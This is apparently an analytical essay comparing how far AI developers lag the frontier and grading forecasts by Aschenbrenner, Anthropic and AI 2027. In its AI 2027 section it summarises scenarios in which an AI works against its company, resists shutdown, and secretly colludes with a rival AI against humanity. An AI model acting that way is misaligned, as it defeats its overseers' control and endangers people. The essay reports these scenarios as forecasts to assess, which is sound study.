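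Arena's order differs from the ECI's. OpenAI was last of the four on Arena in the month its GPT-5.4 Pro reached the top of the ECI. xAI, second on Arena, was more than six ECI points behind OpenAI. People who vote on everyday answers may not notice differences that matter in long or difficult work.

The AI Index often gives these gaps as percentages. Its 2025 edition put the difference between the top two models at 0.7%, down from 4.9% a year earlier. For the 2026 edition, Business Today (2026) reported that the best US model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, and that Stanford considered the gap "effectively closed". But a percentage of a rating is hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the 2.7% to about 1.6% without changing how people vote. The 2.7% gap is about 40 points, enough for the US model to win roughly 56% of votes,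 but none of these figures measures the lag in months.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Its headline rounded the average to three months. The four-month estimate for early 2026 is well inside that interval, and Epoch had changed its averaging method, so the two estimates are weak evidence that the lag grew.

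The gap between open and closed models has varied widely around its average. It briefly disappeared in July 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time. It opened again in September, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models, seven months, is twice its 2025 figure for open-weight models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that Llama counts as open but not as Chinese. Another is that Epoch AI used a stricter rule for the comparison between countries, treating scores as equal only if they were within one point. The longest Chinese lag was 14 months, from GPT-4's release to May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched it.

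Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, was the strongest challenge so far to the idea that China lags behind the US in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. US policymakers had been relying on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

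The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated Kimi K3's lag on two indexes. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, because its ECI score fell between those of two OpenAI models released in February and March. The ECI calculation used a preliminary score, but Epoch's later, higher score falls between the same two models.

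The choice of tests explains much of the difference. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is good at both. The 35 benchmarks Moonshot published lean the same way, with 24 testing vision or agent tasks and none testing cybersecurity. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. The blogger regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better measure of general ability.

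### Public and private tests

Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were about 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on tests with public questions, and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can train a model on public test questions, either on purpose or by failing to remove them from the training data.

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a test, such as 40%, and an open model reaching the same score. It was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has since grown on both public and private tests. The trend is more believable because it appears on both, although older scores often come from the developers themselves.

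Two problems with private tests would make open models' lag behind closed ones look longer than it is. To keep the questions secret, testers usually run Chinese open models on third-party hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Some closed developers have also had more exposure to supposedly private questions than their open rivals.

Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) suggest that hosting faults aren't the whole explanation. CAISI ran DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro on chips it had rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check the setup. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks, some of which aren't public, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the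 results, so it didn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

A test can hide a large gap between two models if both score near the maximum. On a public mathematics test, V4 Pro got 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%.

In July CAISI assessed another Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 six months before GLM-5.2 came out. The narrowing of the gap from eight months to six might mean that Chinese developers were catching up, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

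Epoch acknowledges that its index may understate how far open models lag, because it relies on published benchmark results. In mid-2026, the best open and Chinese models were probably about four to six months behind on public tests, and about six to ten months behind on tasks their developers could not prepare them for.

### Different lags for different skills

A developer can also be level with the leader in one subject and far behind in another. Hacking is the best-measured example, because governments want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model with dangerous skills. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

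On the institute's 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On its simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself, GLM-5.2 matched one from almost seven months earlier. The institute gave less weight to the longer lag because it came from fewer tests. It also warned that its results did not cover the large jump in hacking ability that two US models made in April.

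Later results suggest that the cyber lag did not keep shrinking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers one of the same simulated attacks, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, which had just beaten all its US rivals at building web pages, got to step 17 on average, while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best US models did so about 20 times out of 41.

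In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber ability. Its *Open-weight models* page also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. As of early December 2026, Epoch had not updated its general estimate for open models since May.

### Unreleased models

These lags compare models that testers can use, but a company's best model may be unreleased. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview for a limited programme on 7 April 2026, but its staff had been able to use a version since 24 February. Using Anthropic's own results, scaling01 estimated the model's ECI at about 161. Anthropic's best public model on 24 February was six points lower, a gap of about five months at the current rate of progress. OpenAI led the public rankings that day with 156.2.

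So Anthropic may have been ahead in February, when public scores showed it about two months behind. But the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, and nobody outside OpenAI knew what OpenAI had internally. OpenAI released a model with a similar score on 23 April. Outsiders can reasonably conclude that both companies were near that level in the spring, but they can't tell which got there first.

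Some companies may also delay their releases longer than others for safety testing. The blogger suggests that US developers test more thoroughly than Chinese ones, and that this could add another month to the true Chinese lag.

Lag is usually measured backwards, as the time since the leader first had the ability that the follower has now. A forecaster also needs to know how long the follower will take to match the leader's current ability, which can be much longer. By extending trends in the ECI, scaling01 predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Kimi K3's backward-looking lag was less than half as long. Using only the faster recent progress of Moonshot or Z.ai shortens the predicted lag to about nine months.

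### Late 2026: shared discoveries and unequal work

Research results in late 2026 gave outsiders some evidence about the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an important assumption in computer science that any method for solving 3-SAT, a standard kind of logic puzzle, must take exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the method on 16 October without human input.

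Claude made its discovery ten days before OpenAI's release, so it can't have copied a published proof. The exact lag between the two discoveries is unknown without the date of OpenAI's, but it was probably short. The companies announced a second overlap on 5 December, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

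These overlaps are good evidence that neither company was years ahead of the other in mathematics, but weaker evidence that neither was a few months ahead. When two models solve the same problem, one may have solved it easily and the other only barely, after far more attempts. In the cryptography case, the companies didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't check whether they found the same weaknesses or equally difficult ones. Overlaps are also easier to notice than problems that only one company has solved.

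By contrast, a test of paid work shows a wide gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

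How many months ahead a model is when it scores twice as high depends on the assumed trend. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which is roughly four doublings, or one every three months. If the score doubled at a steady rate, GPT-6 Astra was three months behind. If it instead rose by the same number of percentage points each month, the lag was more than six months. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21%, so the gap between two Anthropic models was as large as the gap between the companies.

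The comparison may already be out of date because GPT-6.2 Astra has replaced GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's strongest public model. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that another new OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol, matched GPT-6 Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15% of the cost per task. That index doesn't measure the same thing as the freelance projects, so it can't show how much of Anthropic's lead on them remains.

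## Situational Awareness and forecasts of a state-led frontier

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, four months after GPT-4 lost its long lead. He predicted that AI development would become concentrated again. He expected the leading companies to get further ahead of their imitators by keeping discoveries secret, and the US government to bring those companies into a single project by 2027 or 2028.

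### Secrets and scarce data

Until about 2022, AI companies published their best methods, so a newcomer with enough money for chips could copy them. In the chapter *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner gave two reasons why this would no longer work. The leading companies had stopped publishing their advances, and they were running out of text to train on. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while one large public copy of the web held only about 30 trillion with duplicates removed.

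Companies would therefore have to invent new kinds of training, such as letting models practise on problems and learn from their mistakes. They would do this in secret, and Aschenbrenner expected some to succeed well before others. A company at the frontier in 2024 might stall while a rival pulled ahead, and open-source developers would find it much harder to compete.

In a later chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he estimated that the secrets of a few American companies could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power. He thought computing power and the efficiency of training methods each grew about threefold a year, or roughly tenfold combined, so a tenfold advantage would equal about one year of progress and a hundredfold advantage about two. This fits his remark elsewhere in the essay that there would be "2-3 or so leading players", with open models a couple of years behind.

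But these leads depended on the companies keeping their secrets, and Aschenbrenner thought they were failing to. Thousands of people had access to the most important ideas, with almost no background checks. He warned that within 12 to 24 months the companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China. He expected the United States to be years ahead if it fixed its security, but thought China could match it otherwise. A strong Chinese competitor in 2026 counts against only the forecast of a long American lead.

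### The Project

*IV. The Project* describes how the US government would take charge. Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after a frightening demonstration of AI hacking or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the companies. The leading companies would then merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, democratic allies would form a coalition, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. By 2028 or 2029, AI would be rapidly improving AI.

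Aschenbrenner thought outright nationalisation was possible, but considered a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud providers more likely. He wrote that the relationship might resemble the one between the Department of Defense and Boeing. It's therefore unclear whether separate companies under strict government control would fulfil the forecast, which makes it hard to grade.

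Aschenbrenner called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", but he also recommended that the government start early, vet researchers, isolate the most important data centres from outside networks, and keep the largest ones in the United States. Someone could accept the forecast and oppose the policy, but the two are hard to separate in practice because he expected the Project for the same reasons he wanted it. He believed that private companies couldn't keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and he predicted that officials would come to agree.

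Such a forecast can also influence the people it is about. In late 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream.

Bostrom also expected governments to step in, but in his main argument one project wins by going through takeoff first. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, the government combines the companies before takeoff, and they could be equally advanced at that point. A close race between OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore hardly evidence against the Project. Aschenbrenner also expected private companies to sell civilian uses of superintelligence once the danger had passed, much as Boeing built bombers for the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner. His forecast therefore allows for one developer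 at the frontier and a large, competitive industry behind it.

Aschenbrenner considered the rivalry between the United States and China the most important. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he used the Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. The US-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. He argued that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. In 2019, Kokotajlo had similarly equated a short lead during faster progress with a longer historical lead, but he applied the idea to AI projects rather than countries.

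Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years, so that it could use some of that time for safety. He thought a two-month lead would leave no time to slow down. He also thought China could compete by building power stations faster and stealing algorithms. He compared dismissing China to dismissing Google in late 2022, when OpenAI looked far ahead, because Google had become a serious competitor within a year and a half. But Google closed much of the gap even though OpenAI had kept GPT-4's methods secret, which counts against his prediction that companies would diverge.

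### How the forecasts stand in late 2026

The grades below are for early December 2026.

| Forecast | Aschenbrenner's date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies' results diverge | The years after 2024 | Mostly wrong so far |
| Two or three leading developers | As AGI approaches | Right on a strict count |
| Open models trail by about two years | As AGI approaches | Wrong so far |
| Key breakthroughs leak to China | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Unclear |
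| US companies merge into one project | Late 2026 to 2028 | Open |
| Congress provides trillions | Late 2026 to 2028 | Open, with little sign of it |
| Democracies form an AI coalition | Around the same time | Open, but moving the other way |

The new training methods are a good test of Aschenbrenner's forecast that secret methods would separate companies. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, using roughly the kind of method he had in mind. DeepSeek released a similar model about four months later, so the method did not separate the two companies for long. By August 2026, seven companies were within about six months of Anthropic, but only OpenAI was within three. "Two or three leading players" is therefore a fair description of the very top, but it leaves out several companies close behind.

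*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of the essay's first two years, attributes China's progress to published papers and reverse engineering rather than stolen model weights. On this view, Aschenbrenner was right that the knowledge would spread but wrong about how. But successful spying might stay hidden, so it is hard to tell whether his forecast of leaks was correct.

Overall, the reviewer judged that Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts had mostly held up by May 2026, while his political ones had mostly not come true. He had correctly expected that models would perform better when given more computing power to answer a question, and that electricity would limit the building of data centres. The reviewer explains that computing trends follow fairly regular curves, unlike elections and alliances. The reviewer also notes that Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund, and that the policies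 he advocates could raise the value of some of its investments.

By May no merger had taken place, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and no coalition had formed. President Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 invoked the Manhattan Project, but it directed the Department of Energy's laboratories to use AI for science. The government also loosened controls on chip exports, which Aschenbrenner had expected it to tighten. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell more advanced chips to China, with a 25% charge on the revenue.

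More recent news shows growing government control without a merger. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Trump was open to the government owning part of the AI companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July his administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

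Congress has also begun to consider formal powers of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. One would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

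These measures support Aschenbrenner's general claim that the state would become heavily involved. They give little support to the prediction of a merger, since a government can license and audit several competing companies. The plan Stan (2026) described in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* is evidence against a merger. In November the administration intended to name more than two dozen such champions and help them sell abroad.

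The deadline is still up to two years away, and Aschenbrenner expected the government to act late and suddenly. In 1939 Einstein wrote to the president about an atomic bomb, but the United States began a full-scale effort only in December 1941. In 2020 the US government went from near inaction on Covid to spending trillions within weeks. A lack of preparation in 2026 is therefore only modest evidence about what the government will do in 2028.

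The forecast also depends on whether officials believe AGI is close, because if they don't, they have much less reason to reorganise an industry around it. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) argued that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* gives one reason they might mislead: a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which states can control, while anyone who steals a model can copy it without limit. This is a better argument against a lasting US monopoly than against the forecast of a merger, since a government could attempt a Manhattan Project for AI even if the analogy is poor.

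### The dispute over open models

Aschenbrenner expected open models to lag the frontier by a couple of years, but in mid-2026 the best ones were probably no more than ten months behind, even on tests their developers couldn't prepare for.

In his defence, the best models did stay closed, apart from the brief tie in July 2024. Unreleased models may also make the real gap larger than public scores suggest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition with China, reports that Chinese companies seem to be starting to keep their best models private.

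Aschenbrenner also gave no firm date for the two-year lag in open models. He tied it to the approach of AGI and to data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars, so it could still appear. His forecast seems wrong so far, but a forecast that open models would never quite catch up would have been right.

Aschenbrenner's argument for secrecy depended on closed models keeping their lead. If a rival can download a similar model after six months, securing the labs gains about six months, far less than the two years he considered healthy. But he also thought a lead of only months might be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion.

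Distillation may explain why some open models are so close to the frontier. The gap might widen towards what Aschenbrenner expected if the closed companies could prevent distillation, but if they can't, hiding their methods protects them less than he thought.

### Chips and the gap between countries

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also expected a contest between countries, but thought that access to chips would decide it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which he wrote in January 2025 shortly after DeepSeek released R1, he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several US companies to have enough chips, but it was uncertain whether China would.

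If it did, Amodei expected a "bipolar world" in which both countries had such AI. He doubted the two would stay balanced, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If it didn't, he expected a "unipolar world", at least for a time, in which only the United States and its allies had the technology. They might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI.

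Amodei was counting countries and their allies, not companies. The world would still be unipolar in his sense if five US companies had equally good models and China had nothing comparable. His forecast is therefore little help in predicting whether one company will dominate.

He didn't think DeepSeek had disproved the case for export controls. The company reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had. He thought its V3 model, on which it built R1, came close to US models that were seven to ten months older. He argued that a country might smuggle in a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide purchases of ten or a hundred billion.

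Amodei also made a smaller prediction in the essay. He thought several companies could make good reasoning models only because the method was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as spending rose. But nineteen months later, eight companies could still make them.

His main forecast runs to the end of 2027 and has not yet been resolved. So far, Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with much less computing capacity, which fits neither of his two worlds well. This may be because a shortage of chips limits how many copies of a model a country can run more than it limits the quality of its best model. In that case, China could have AI as capable as America's but run far fewer copies of it.

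Anthropic extended the forecast in May 2026 with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, blocked Chinese access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, and curbed distillation. US models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains ground by adopting AI quickly and selling it cheaply abroad. Anthropic gives neither scenario a probability and treats the outcome as a choice for US policymakers.

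In the better scenario, the leading companies are few and all American. Anthropic therefore expects a quite different outcome from Aschenbrenner for the same year, in which the companies are still separate and the government protects their lead from outside.

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also disagree about what China lacks. Aschenbrenner thought China could probably make or buy enough chips, and that better security for algorithms mattered more than export controls. Anthropic argues that progress in algorithms depends on chips, because a company with more computing power can run more experiments and find more improvements. Neither account easily explains why Chinese companies are close to the frontier. Aschenbrenner could attribute it to leaks, while Anthropic attributes it to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation.

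Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. In its preferred scenario, Chinese companies hardly compete for customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies", and it wants Congress to make clear that distilling its models without permission is illegal. Export controls might also leave more chips for American buyers. Amodei denied in 2025 that the controls were a way to avoid competition, and Anthropic cites Chinese executives who call the chip shortage their main constraint. Those executives want to buy the chips, so they may have reason to stress the shortage. Estimates of the Chinese lag from Epoch AI and CAISI are more independent, but they don't show how much of the lag export controls caused.

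The lead in Anthropic's first scenario would require Chinese models to improve more slowly than US models. Suppose they were six months behind in mid-2026. To be 12 months behind by mid-2028, they would have to progress at three-quarters of the US pace, making 18 months of US progress in two years, and to be 24 months behind, they would have to slow to a quarter of the pace, making only six months of progress. Tighter controls could plausibly produce the smaller slowdown, but the larger one would be a drastic break with the record since 2023. Two months after Anthropic published the scenarios, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was about five months behind on Epoch AI's index and so closer to the second scenario.

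## AI 2027 and its authors' later revisions

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, ten months after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to combine the leading companies before takeoff. In *AI 2027*, the companies are still separate when takeoff begins, and one of them is months ahead.

The authors named the leading AI company in AI 2027 OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one. They left its US rivals unnamed and imagined them three to nine months behind in late 2025. The invented name doesn't explain this gap, since the authors could have hidden the leader's identity without putting it far ahead. They meant the scenario as a prediction, but thought it was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because in 2027 the story's AIs begin to have large effects on AI research.

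### How the leads change in the scenario

OpenBrain concentrates on building AIs that help with AI research. The AI Futures Project measures their effect with an AI R&D multiplier, which is how many times faster a company improves its algorithms with AI than it would without. The multiplier excludes growth in computing power, which accounts for about half of AI progress and doesn't speed up in the story, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March, 10 in June and 25 in August.

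In AI 2027, OpenBrain's rivals often seem to be catching up because OpenBrain keeps its best models private for months. In early 2026, several companies match its latest public model, one of them with an open-weight model. OpenBrain then releases Agent-1, which it has been using internally, and is clearly ahead again. In July 2027, its US rivals release models that come close to the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain, which has had Agent-3 since the spring, responds by releasing a cheaper version of it.

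OpenBrain's rivals are six months behind in July, still within the original range of three to nine months, but that lag now represents a much larger gap in capability. If each multiplier on algorithmic progress holds until the scenario gives the next one, OpenBrain makes about 28 months' worth of ordinary progress between January and the end of June. The rivals ask the government to slow OpenBrain down, but the President is already on its side.

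China starts about six months behind in mid-2026, with roughly 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Its government begins to merge the country's AI research under one company, DeepCent, and builds a giant data centre for it. According to the AI Futures Project's summary, this site gives DeepCent about as much computing power as a single top US company has. But DeepCent keeps falling behind on algorithms because it has weaker models to help with research.

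In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027. By August, the theft has helped DeepCent come within two months of OpenBrain and overtake OpenBrain's US rivals, although those rivals together have at least three times DeepCent's computing power. DeepCent's multiplier for algorithmic research is 10 in August, the same as OpenBrain's in June. OpenBrain's has reached 25 by August, so it does in one month the research that would take DeepCent two and a half.

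| Date in the story | DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About 6 months | Shortage of chips |
| August 2027 | 2 months | Theft of Agent-2 and research secrets |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | OpenBrain's faster automated research |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | About level | OpenBrain's decision to stop using Agent-4 |
| February 2028, slowdown ending | Slightly behind | OpenBrain's takeover of its rivals' computing power |

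The story splits in October 2027. OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, and its safety team suspects the model is working against the company. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. One of the main arguments for continuing is that DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the AI Futures Project's race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain's lead grows to three months, and the US turns down a Chinese offer to pause. But the lead doesn't allow OpenBrain's AI to take over alone. In 2028 the Chinese AI recognises what its American counterpart is doing, and the two secretly agree to support each other against humanity. They then design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which replaces them both and wipes out almost everyone in 2030. An agreement between two AIs has thus produced a singleton, a single AI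 with no rivals.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains a model that humans can understand better. The new model's multiplier is 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent starts to shrink. To protect that lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence. He closes the AGI projects of the five largest trailing US companies, reducing the number of US projects from six to one, and sells most of those companies' computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%.

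By December OpenBrain and DeepCent are nevertheless level. But OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power and slowly moves ahead again. By February 2028 its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing the Chinese project by 40%. That summer the two countries' AIs make a secret deal and again agree to design a Consensus-1 to enforce it.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain absorbs its US competitors while DeepCent is catching up, rather than eliminating them by steadily outpacing them. This happens only because the government steps in and the rivals' leaders cooperate in return for a share of control. The authors thought the takeover would be a political and legal nightmare if the rivals resisted.

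The scenario's estimate for China has been more accurate than its estimate for the US companies. The best Chinese models in mid-2026 were probably four to ten months behind the best US models, depending on the test, which fits the scenario's six-month lag for DeepCent fairly well. There is little sign so far of Chinese developers merging into a single project, which happens by roughly mid-2027 in the scenario. In August 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek had competing models within about two ECI points of one another.

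### Leaks and regression to the mean

One critic said AI 2027 was very wrong to have a single front-runner with competitors more than three months behind, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already close together. The critic expected them to stay close because researchers change jobs and take ideas with them, people talk at parties, and companies publish results or spy on one another. OpenAI had once had a clear lead and lost it.

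The AI Futures Project's scenario includes some of these leaks. In May 2027, OpenBrain's staff go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies, and many of the company's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. Yet while a spy's leaks help China, OpenBrain's US rivals don't visibly benefit from its secrets. Security clearances and wiretaps later make leaks less likely, but only after OpenBrain has built up much of its advantage. The scenario doesn't really explain why the other US companies learn so little before then.

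One of the scenario's authors accepted part of the criticism, having come to think over the previous six months that the race was closer than expected. The author considered this a point against *AI 2027*, but still thought one clear leader was a reasonable guess. The author argued that if the companies were level only because OpenAI had faltered, "regression to the mean" would give one company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years.

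Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more typical ones. Applied to the lead, it amounts to a simple formula:

expected lead = average lead + persistence × (current lead − average lead)

Persistence is the fraction of today's deviation from the long-run average lead that will remain at a later date. Suppose the companies are level today and a quarter of the deviation will remain in two years. The expected lead in two years is then three months if the average is four months, but about three weeks if the average is one month. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the average, which the reply didn't include.

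The record since 2023 leaves it unclear what average to use for how long a model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. GPT-4 stayed there for almost a year, while the models that followed typically lasted about seven weeks, so including GPT-4 raises the average a lot. But GPT-4 led when hardly anyone else had trained a model of that size, and those conditions are unlikely to return while several companies can each spend tens of billions of dollars.

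The size of the leader's advantage also depends on the number of serious competitors. Suppose each company's position varies independently around the same average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months. With two companies, the leader will be ahead by 3.4 months on average. With five, the average lead over the runner-up falls to two months, because another company is more likely to be well above average too. If the number of serious competitors has grown since GPT-4, the typical lead has probably shrunk.

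It is also easy to predict that a tie will end, because almost any change will put one company in front, whether or not OpenAI recovers. The predicted size of the lead is more useful, and "a couple of months" is below the scenario's range of three to nine months. The reply still supports the idea of a leader, but that leader would lack most of OpenBrain's advantage.

Regression to the mean also makes long leads less likely to last, so the rivals of a company that is unusually far ahead should be expected to catch up. AI 2027 requires OpenBrain to stay in front from late 2025 until takeoff, which is a stronger claim than saying that some company will usually be two months ahead.

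So far, events fit the weaker claim. Epoch AI's figures for August 2026 put Anthropic at most about two months ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI regained the lead in December 2025, which looks like the recovery the author had in mind, but lost it to a different company in June 2026. A few changes of leader are too little evidence to distinguish regression to a stable average from ordinary fluctuation.

### The grading of early 2026

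Lifland and Kokotajlo published their grading of the scenario's 2025 predictions on 12 February 2026. The AI Futures Project found that the scenario's numerical measures had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. The graders estimated a 0 to 2 month lead among the top US companies in one sentence, without explaining how they reached the estimate or whether it included unreleased models.

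A reader complained in the comments that the authors hadn't named the leading company, and asked how they could grade themselves without doing so. The reader also doubted that any company led overall, because each had specialised and was ahead in a different area.

The complaint is partly fair. The graders didn't have to name a leader, because a range that starts at zero allows for a tie. But without a named company or test, nobody else can repeat the estimate. The estimate also covered a time when the ranking of developers was changing quickly.

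*AI 2027* had suggested that OpenBrain would use Agent-1 in secret for at least four months. The reader also guessed that real customers were getting the best coding agents after a delay of only about one month, which leaves less room for a hidden lead. Anthropic moved back towards the scenario's pattern in April, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group.

The grading also gives a possible reason why the race was closer than expected. OpenBrain's advantage in the story comes partly from AIs that speed up its research more than its rivals' AIs do. The graders thought that the real speed-up was behind schedule. They had lowered their estimate of it for early 2025, and their estimate for the end of that year was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. If AI wasn't yet speeding up anyone's research very much, a small advantage in models couldn't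 have grown much this way. This is little evidence of what will happen when the speed-up is larger.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also later forecast a longer takeoff than the one in *AI 2027*, so a given lead would cover less of it. In the scenario, OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence nine months later, in December. A rival three to nine months behind therefore trails by a third of the takeoff or more, up to its full length. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this stage was about one year and Lifland's was about two. A two-month lead would be a sixth of the takeoff on Kokotajlo's median and a twelfth on Lifland's.

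By Bostrom's comparison of the length of takeoff with the lag between projects, the newer figures make it much less likely that one project will finish takeoff before the next begins. In the original scenario, the leader could have finished before the slowest of its rivals began. With the newer figures, all the top US companies would go through most of takeoff together, unless the leader's advantage grew during it.

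### A sequel with three close companies

Veld's scenario of superhuman AIs competing for control came out on 11 January 2026, a month before the grading. Veld deliberately changed two things from *AI 2027*: OpenBrain has two strong US rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. He kept the dates the same to make the effects of these changes easier to see.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's leaders, helped choose the events and broadly agreed that they were at least plausible, although Kokotajlo thought the story moved a bit too fast and was a bit too optimistic. He could also imagine the United States refusing to negotiate and winning outright. The close race at the start was an extrapolation from the state of the industry, so it is better evidence of what the team expected than the later events are.

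In the scenario, each US company leads in a different area at the start of 2027. Elaris Labs has the most reliable assistant, NeuroMorph leads on nearly every coding test, and OpenBrain has the best automated researcher, which puts it a month ahead in AI research. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2.

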